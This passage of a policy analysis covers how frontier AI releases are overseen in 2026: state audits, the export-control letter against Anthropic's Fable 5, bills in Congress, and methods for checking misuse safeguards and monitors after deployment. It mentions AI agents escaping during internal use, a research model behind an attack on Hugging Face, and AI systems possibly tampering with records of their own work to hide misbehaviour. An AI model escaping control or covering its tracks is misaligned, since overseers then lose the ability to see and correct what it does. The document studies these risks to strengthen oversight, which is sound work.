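Audits alone will not remove the incentive to set loose standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that Illinois auditors will check companies against their own standards, and loose standards are easy to meet. An auditor could still help by listing every clause too vague to audit. The Illinois text lets auditors recommend improvements to a company's compliance processes, and those recommendations could include such a list.

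The EU's code is better on this point because it sets a minimum. A signatory can choose its own limit for cyber risk, but it cannot leave cyber risk out, and it has to explain the limit to a regulator that can demand more. The states could copy this without writing technical rules by requiring every commitment to be specific enough for an auditor to check. New York's new office may be able to do this by regulation.

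Two further rules would have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex. The first would require a company to publish any change or clarification before the release it affects, rather than up to 30 days after making it. The second would have the regulator apply the stricter reading when a safety promise has two reasonable ones, much as courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. OpenAI would then have had a reason to find the ambiguity itself before February. A company might respond by deleting the promise, so the second rule would work only alongside minimum commitments that no company can delete.

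## How the US government controls releases

No federal statute specifies when a US developer may release an AI model. But in the summer of 2026, the federal government took one company's models off the market by sending a letter that relied on export controls, which mostly govern sales of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. It also asked another company to narrow a release, and the company did so. That request came weeks after an executive order that was supposed to keep such cooperation voluntary.

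### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate leading models. Trump called off a signing ceremony on May 21 because he worried that the order would weaken America's lead in AI.

The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is largely about defending computer networks. Section 3, which covers new models, gave officials until August 1 to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models have reached that threshold, after consulting other officials. The order itself does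 not define "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' note *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

The framework considers only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Good filters would not obviously exempt a model, because the benchmark measures what the model can do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so they would presumably get the same rating despite their different safeguards.

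Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The government's access lasts up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners. Many summaries say only that it lasts up to 30 days before release, which readers could take to mean public release.

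Suppose a developer gives a model to the government on March 1 and to banks and power companies on March 31. The order limits the time between those dates, but not how long these partners can then have the model before everyone else does. It also sets no condition for ending the restricted stage.

Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Two later clauses make the disclaimer much weaker. One preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, so the Commerce Department did not contradict the order when it used export law to demand a licence for Fable 5 ten days later. The other prevents anyone from using the order to claim rights in court, so Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the disclaimer.

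### How a hosted model became an export

Export law usually concerns things that leave the country, such as chips or machine tools, but US regulations also cover some disclosures made inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a colleague with foreign citizenship, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a "deemed export". The June directive extended this approach to hosted models by requiring an export licence for a foreign national's use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even within the country.

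The department's regulations let it tell a single company by letter that certain exports need a licence, without first publishing a rule or hearing objections. It used such a letter in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China, and the June letter appears to have worked the same way. A licence requirement is not formally a ban, but Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it could comply only by blocking all users.

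Three days later, Egan (2026) described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Egan is a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department.

An obvious weak point in the legal theory is that a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so a user in Seoul who sends a question receives an answer but not the model. In a 2009 advisory opinion, Commerce's own export control bureau treated providing computing power over a network as a service outside the export rules. Offering a hosted model looks more like that service than like shipping a chip.

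The government could reply that the model's answers are what matter, because dangerous technology does leave the country if Fable 5 writes a working exploit for someone abroad. This is a reasonable argument for controlling exploits, but the letter also covered people who used the model for ordinary tasks such as translation. The department would have to show that dangerous uses could not be separated from ordinary ones, and Anthropic's filters were meant to separate them.

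A company has limited options for testing these points in court, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the law that normally lets courts review agency decisions. It could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In Junger v. Daley, a dispute over export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts have not settled whether that protection extends to a model's answers. The department withdrew the controls after 18 days, so its legal theory apparently remains untested, and it can use that theory again.

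### GPT-5.6: a request instead of a letter

OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request, without being required to. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) treats the resulting arrangement as licensing in practice, despite the order's disclaimer.

OpenAI published GPT-5.6's system card on July 9, more than three weeks before officials had to finish designing the framework. So the request probably came before there was a settled procedure for making such requests or for ending the restriction. OpenAI later widened access. The executive order provides no test for when to do this, so it can't be used to judge the timing. An assessor would need to know who approved each early customer, and whether access widened because officials were satisfied or because nobody objected.

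A request is less burdensome than a licence requirement, because the company keeps its product and can negotiate. But OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best models in one evening, and a company in that position may find a request hard to refuse. A request that a company cannot safely refuse has much the same effect as an order, but there is no written demand for a court or a journalist to examine.

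### The role of CAISI

AI companies usually deal with CAISI when the government tests their models, but the executive order does not name it. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the order gives NIST's director only a consulting role. The NSA has the power to decide which models are covered.

CAISI had no legal power to approve Fable 5, but in June it helped to reject Anthropic's first repairs to the model. Its opinion mattered because the department it belongs to could keep the export controls in place.

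The US government's access to models also began with voluntary agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes early agreements that let NIST obtain major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. They did not provide for publishing test results or include all the leading developers.

OpenAI has proposed making a CAISI evaluation mandatory before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that under this proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. If CAISI could thoroughly test only one model a month and three companies each submitted one in the same month, two of the models could be released without a complete evaluation. This could happen without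 coordination, since companies tend to release models in response to one another.

### What the unpublished framework leaves open

The administration had not published the framework by mid-October. The open questions Conner lists include which models it covers, who can see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November 2026, The Information reported that officials were still withholding the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

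| Question | What the order provides | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a threshold for hacking ability | The threshold, and which models have crossed it |
| Which tests? | A classified benchmark | How testers treat the model's safeguards |
| What counts as good enough? | No standard | Whether a model can pass, or its developer just waits |
| When can access widen? | No rule for public release | Who can object, and by when |
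| Can a developer appeal? | No rights enforceable in court | Whether officials will review a decision themselves |

Whether foreign governments can have access to models before release affects safety. AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards before launch, and its reports are among the few detailed public accounts of how well such safeguards work. If the framework kept models from AISI until after release, developers would lose a skilled tester when its findings are easiest to act on.

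A developer that has seen the framework may know some of the answers, but its customers and smaller competitors may not. The public also cannot check whether officials follow their own procedure.

### The government's case

Officials were responding to new capabilities in AI models. The House Republican Policy Committee's (2026) summary of the order cites models that can find unknown software flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with very little human involvement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents early cooperation as a way to protect critical infrastructure while keeping the country's lead in AI.

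Speed is a good argument for informal control. The government could restrict Fable 5 within hours of deciding to, whereas legislation or ordinary rulemaking would have taken months or years. A new model can also have abilities that the people who wrote the rules did not anticipate.

There are also reasons for secrecy. The NSA knows about attacks and weaknesses that it can't describe in public. Publishing a benchmark would show hostile governments which abilities worry the agency, and would let developers train their models to score well or badly on it.

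But this justifies secrecy only for the test questions, and the government could publish the procedure without helping hackers. Security clearance decisions involve classified information, yet the government publishes the criteria for granting clearances and lets people appeal a refusal. It could likewise publish who decides about a model, how long the decision takes, what kinds of evidence count and how a developer can contest the result.

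The administration also argues that cooperation works better than regulation. On September 29 it announced a second executive order, on "super intelligence", and an agreement with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the announcement to praise working with the companies instead of regulating them. The agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

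The White House task force on AI has moved fairly quickly. It adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On December 3 its chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a "nonbinding accord" (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The six companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These commitments concern how companies run themselves and do not specify what the government needs to see from a developer before a release.

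### The critics' case

Without a published standard, nobody can show that officials treated two companies alike, and the summer's evidence suggests they did not. AISI repeatedly broke the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 but, in a brief test, made only partial progress against those on Anthropic's Fable 5. Yet officials imposed a licence requirement backed by criminal penalties on Anthropic and only made a request of OpenAI.

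Officials may have had a good reason for treating the two companies differently. They thought Anthropic's model was more dangerous, worried about some Mythos customers, and reportedly saw Anthropic as uncooperative. If the last point mattered, the difference in treatment was partly due to cooperation. Regulators often consider cooperation when choosing a penalty, but it is a poor measure of a model's safety.

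The arrangement also depends on companies' goodwill. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models or if the review is too short to find the risks. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could choose not to ask whether its model is covered. Officials could then threaten an export order, but they would first have to learn enough about the model to justify one, and they would know least about a company that had kept them out.

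These controls also depend on the government's goodwill. A future administration could use the same powers against a company it dislikes, or stop examining dangerous models, without changing any published rule. This is the main practical problem for a reader judging whether a developer met its conditions, because a press release stating that the government raised no objection shows little unless the government has said what it would have objected to.

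### Three proposals in Congress

Three bills would replace much of this with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on December 4. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
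|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Approval before release | No general requirement | Required for advanced models | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
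| Power to block | Yes, but no binding safety standards | Yes, by withholding approval | Yes, for unacceptably dangerous models |

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. That would still be a substantial change, because a licensing law can give applicants criteria, deadlines and a way to challenge a refusal, and a private request offers none of these.

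Under licensing, a developer needs approval before releasing a model, so a backlog at the regulator delays every model, including harmless ones. If the regulator instead has to step in to block a release, a backlog lets models through unexamined. Licensing is safer for models that could do irreversible damage, provided that the law keeps this category small.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure. The July version, which Trahan has since revised, included an annual audit, public registration and incident reports, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the July bill sorted developers into three groups. A company counted as "large" if it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. This definition would cover a heavily funded start-up with revenue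 below California's $500 million threshold.

The same version, set out in the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If the power to block depended on that definition, the regulator would have to predict harm on that scale before acting. That would be hard to do for a jailbreak like the one that led to the Fable 5 order, so the requirement would probably have prevented the order.

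Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before public release, so testing would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. CAISI would become a regulator that could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved, so it could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research.

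Government evaluators embedded with a developer get better access than an outside firm would, and the developer doesn't pay them. But embedding them concentrates the work in CAISI, whose capacity is already in doubt. Independent organisations could hire faster, although a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator has some influence over it. The better choice depends largely on how much Congress will spend on CAISI.

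*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, describes civil penalties, due process and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That wording would have given Anthropic something specific to dispute in June. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. During that time, the government could halt models without yet having the standards and evaluators to judge them properly.

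In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Some safety advocates might therefore prefer the present arrangement to a weak law. The government's current vague powers are unfair to developers, but they leave officials free to act, and a statute with a high threshold could take that freedom away.

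None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that there was little consensus in Congress and that the president still opposed regulation. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy, and was still a discussion draft in early December. Democrats take over Congress in January, which should improve the bills' chances, but Trump could veto whatever they pass.

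A new regulator would not by itself end the use of export controls either. Unless Congress also limits the Commerce Department's power to use them, the department could license a model under published standards and then stop it with another letter.

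## Checking from outside whether the safeguards still work

A filter that passed its tests in June may no longer work in September, because attackers find new methods and the developer keeps changing the classifiers, the fallback model and the list of exempt customers. Most outsiders can see only how many incidents have become public. A low number may reflect good safeguards, poor detection or few attempts to get past them.

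The number of known incidents is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the share that get through, and then by the share of those that somebody detects. The invented figures below give two known incidents under each explanation.

| Explanation | Attempts | Get through | Share detected | Known incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good safeguards | 1,000 | 4 (0.4%) | 50% | 2 |
| Poor detection | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 1% | 2 |
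| Few attackers | 20 | 4 (20%) | 50% | 2 |

In the second case, 198 successful attacks remain unknown. In the third, little harm has happened yet, but it will increase as soon as there are more attackers. Airport security seems to have been an example of the third case. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Attacks on aircraft were still very rare, presumably because few people attempted them.

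An outside check therefore has to measure how many attacks get through separately from how many the developer detects.

### Attacking the live system again

Testers can measure how many attacks get through by repeating known attacks on the version customers use. They need ordinary accounts, a fixed set of harmful requests, and the developer's written promise not to ban or sue them. They also need to record the date and model version, since the developer may change a classifier without announcing it. For GPT-5.5, the obvious first test would have been the attack whose fix AISI could not verify before release.

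Some of the attacks should be new each month, because the developer may have trained its filters on the old ones. Even then, the test misses any method the testers did not think of, and a fault that appears the day after a test can go unnoticed for a month.

The closest published examples are tests of the systems that monitor a company's own AI agents. METR's *Updates* list two such tests in 2026. In March, a METR employee reported on three weeks spent attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety group, reported on three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. Three weeks of work by one or two people costs little compared with developing these models, so developers could repeat such tests often.

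### Planting accounts

To measure how well the developer detects misuse, outside testers can open accounts and misuse the model without the monitoring team's knowledge. They follow a script based on a scenario from the threat model, such as breaking into a company's network, but attack only systems they own. One or two senior people at the developer have to know about the test so that the developer doesn't report the testers to the police.

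Suppose the monitoring team closes 45 of 60 planted accounts, a detection rate of 75% with a margin of error from about 63% to 84%. The testers should also report how long each account stayed open, because closing an account after a month does little against an attack that takes three hours. If the same team found 30 real abusive accounts in that period, a 75% detection rate would suggest there were about 40 in total.

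The last step depends on the planted accounts resembling the real ones. Sixty accounts opened in one week with similar payment cards would be too easy to catch. Professional testers may also be more cautious than a typical criminal or less cautious than a spy agency, so an assessor should report separate rates for crude and careful scripts.

### Auditing records and decisions

An auditor can take a sample of flags and check who reviewed each one, how quickly, and whether the response followed the company's rules. The auditor should also read a sample of unflagged sessions, since the flagged ones can't show what the classifiers miss. The auditor has to choose both samples.

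Reading unflagged sessions takes a lot of work when misuse is rare. At five minutes each, an auditor would need 2,500 hours to read 30,000 random sessions. If none showed misuse, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 10,000, which could still mean up to 100 harmful sessions in every million. Auditors can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from subjects such as virology and network security, but they will then learn less about other subjects.

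Retention limits also affect the timing of audits. If a developer deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days, an auditor who visits every three months can read only those from the last month. Monthly visits on unannounced dates would cover more. But no visit can recover the conversations of customers who are exempt from retention, and a cloud company may hold others. An AI agent might also tamper with the records of its own work. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and it recommends protecting the tools that record their actions as critical security infrastructure.

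### Incident data and independent researchers

Victims, police forces and other companies sometimes discover misuse that the developer missed. Their reports are valuable because they don't depend on the developer's classifiers. But a victim may have no way to tell that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. Mandatory reporting of serious incidents in the EU and some US states helps regulators more than the public, because many of the reports stay confidential.

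Raw incident counts can also be misleading. If incidents rise from 10 to 20 while use of the model triples, the incident rate has fallen. Assessors therefore need usage figures and a stable definition of an incident as well as the count. After a serious incident, outsiders also need access to find out why it happened. In July, METR proposed what questions such an investigation should answer, what access it might require and how investigators should share their findings.

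Independent researchers can find problems that no contracted assessor is looking for. They can do much of this through an ordinary account if the developer's terms permit it and the developer keeps old versions available long enough for others to repeat the work. But they can't see how the monitoring team responds. If a researcher gets past a filter and keeps the account, the developer may have missed it, or may have noticed and decided to wait. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

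### Estimating the misuse that nobody found

Comparing what two sources detect can give an estimate of what both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose a developer's classifiers find 40 abusive accounts in a month. Separately, reports from victims and outside investigators lead to 25, and 10 accounts appear on both lists. The classifiers therefore caught 10 of the 25 accounts that the other source found, or 40%. If they caught 40% of all abusive accounts, and that came to 40 accounts, there were about 100:

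estimated total = (40 × 25) / 10 = 100

The two sources together found 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different accounts, which leaves about 45 of the estimated 100 undetected. Because only 10 accounts appeared in both sources, chance has a large effect on the estimate, and a reasonable range for the total is about 60 to 130.

The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an account found by the first is no more likely than any other account to be found by the second. In practice, both will tend to find the same careless users. The next table shows a month with 200 abusive accounts, of which 40 are obvious and 160 belong to careful users. Within each group, the two sources are independent.

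| | Accounts | Found by classifiers | Found by outside reports | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| Careful | 160 | 16 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 25 | 10 |

The totals match the first example, so the formula again gives 100, but the true number is 200 and 145 accounts went undetected. The obvious accounts produce most of the overlap, which makes both sources look better at finding abuse than they are, so the developer undercounts the users it should worry about most. The formula would still give 100 if there were another 500 accounts that neither source could detect, for instance among customers whose conversations nobody keeps.

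The estimate can also be too high. If one list contains mainly stolen accounts and the other mainly accounts used to ask about weapons, few accounts will appear on both. The same happens if staff fail to recognise that two records belong to one person. It seems more likely, though, that both lists contain the same obvious cases, which makes the estimate too low, so a developer should usually treat it as a minimum. The developer can improve the estimate by calculating it separately for crude and careful misuse, and by comparing it with the detection rate for planted accounts.

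### METR inside Anthropic

Planting accounts and auditing records both need the company's cooperation. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors work inside their companies, which could in principle make such tests routine.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The six members have company equipment and office space. Their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

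METR's earlier reviews had found faults in Anthropic's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report.

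In November, METR published a finding that the public could not have reached alone. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up that AI gave its research at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below double, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold.

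METR also made its own estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The range includes values below and above two, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of two.

Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that outsiders can't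 examine. She adds that companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify.

Her criticism applies best to questions that have no settled methods, such as whether a model might escape human control. Checks on misuse safeguards can be much more concrete. A developer could report that its monitoring caught 45 of 60 planted accounts without helping a rival train a model. It might have to keep the scripts secret, but commercial secrecy would be a poor reason to withhold the result.

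### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on November 16 that give them less access than he promised.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Meant to be ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
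| Scope | Anthropic's risk assessments, starting with AI research speed | Model behaviour and monitoring, in training and internal use |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk staff | Selected models, records and employees |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request it for confidential information |
| Publication | No company veto | Allowed, with limits on some subjects and sources |
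| Findings by early December | Two reports on AI research speed | Apparently none yet |

The four assessors have different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than auditing.

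Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the conditions. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. The ban on publishing is a serious restriction, because the July attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

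Under a different restriction, Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo Research would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether employees' most candid accounts are published.

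Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme was far narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but has not kept Altman's promise, and both judgements seem right.

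A bigger gap for anyone judging a public release is that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's programme has yet produced a public test of whether the filters and monitoring around a released model still stop outside attackers. OpenAI's first assessments cover training and internal use, and METR's November reports on Anthropic cover the pace of AI research. Later assessments may test those safeguards, since Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

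Outside assessors have a good reason to start inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. But customers misuse models after release, and an assessor who leaves before then can't measure that misuse.

### Independence

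Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

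METR has some financial independence. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so it could probably keep operating without Anthropic's cooperation. Transluce also takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot. METR's willingness to publish that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold is further evidence of its independence, although it agreed with the company that the risk was low. Publishing a finding that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model would be a harder test of that independence.

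The objection that a company can revoke an assessor's access is the hardest to answer. Social ties between assessors and companies are hard to avoid in a small field, but a company can reduce their effect by using several assessors. If it can revoke access at any time, though, it can do so because of a bad report. A law could require a company that revokes access to find a replacement assessor and publish its reason.

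Deep access also creates a security risk. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation with access to several leading developers will attract more such attempts, so its staff have good reason to work on the developers' own equipment.

### Cruise and the missing part of the video

A regulator that can withdraw a permit has authority METR lacks, but it may still depend on the company for information. In 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run cars without drivers in San Francisco. On October 2 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

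Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise showed a video that ended at the first stop and did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, three weeks after the crash, and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars.

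Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. Cruise's staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging and had not described it, though more than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm did not find that the staff had intended to deceive anyone.

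If the firm is right, a regulator can be misinformed even without a deliberate lie. The DMV needed its own copy of the raw recording and a written answer about what else had happened. It was also lucky that the crash happened on a public street and that another agency had the facts. When someone misuses an AI model, the developer may hold the only record of the conversation. A release condition should therefore entitle the regulator to the original logs within a fixed number of days, and a company presentation should not count as a substitute.

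### Ratings of company policies

Several organisations publish scores comparing AI companies' safety practices. The scores are convenient for a buyer or an official with little time, but they mostly measure what companies have written, organised and disclosed.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, gives companies letter grades based partly on their answers to a survey. In its published answers, OpenAI stated that outside groups had tested its o3 model before release, naming the US and UK safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A grader can confirm that such tests took place, but the answer doesn't establish what the testers found, whether OpenAI fixed any problems, or whether the fixes still work.

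Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores disclosure item by item. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI 0 for explaining how it acquired its training data, because the company had offered only a general description. A company can score high on transparency and low on safety, or the reverse. A company that published its filter's 50% failure rate would deserve credit for openness, while one with an excellent filter would get none if it published no results.

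Good policies probably make good safeguards more likely, because a company has to think about a risk to write about it. But reading a policy won't show that a filter stopped working after an update, or that a monitor doesn't cover one type of test, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Ratings also go out of date quickly, since a company may replace its model and classifiers within months of the survey. An official can reasonably ask more questions after a poor rating, but shouldn't accept a good one as evidence that a release condition is being met.

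### A credible check after deployment

A check that could tell good safeguards from poor detection or a lack of attackers would contain:

- a written claim for each safeguard, with a pass mark set before the test and the exact versions of the model and filters;
- regular attacks on the live system through ordinary accounts, including some new methods and any old attack whose repair nobody has verified;
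- planted accounts that the monitoring team doesn't know about, with the share caught and the time taken;
- random samples of flagged and unflagged sessions, chosen by the auditor, with a list of the customers and cloud services the audit could not cover;
- an estimate of undetected misuse, given as a range and treated as a minimum if both sources tend to find the same obvious cases;
- original incident records, delivered to the assessor by a fixed deadline;
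- an assessor whom the company does not pay and cannot dismiss over a finding, who publishes every refusal of access and the effect of every redaction, and gives a regulator the full report;
- a stated result that obliges the developer to repair, restrict or suspend the model.
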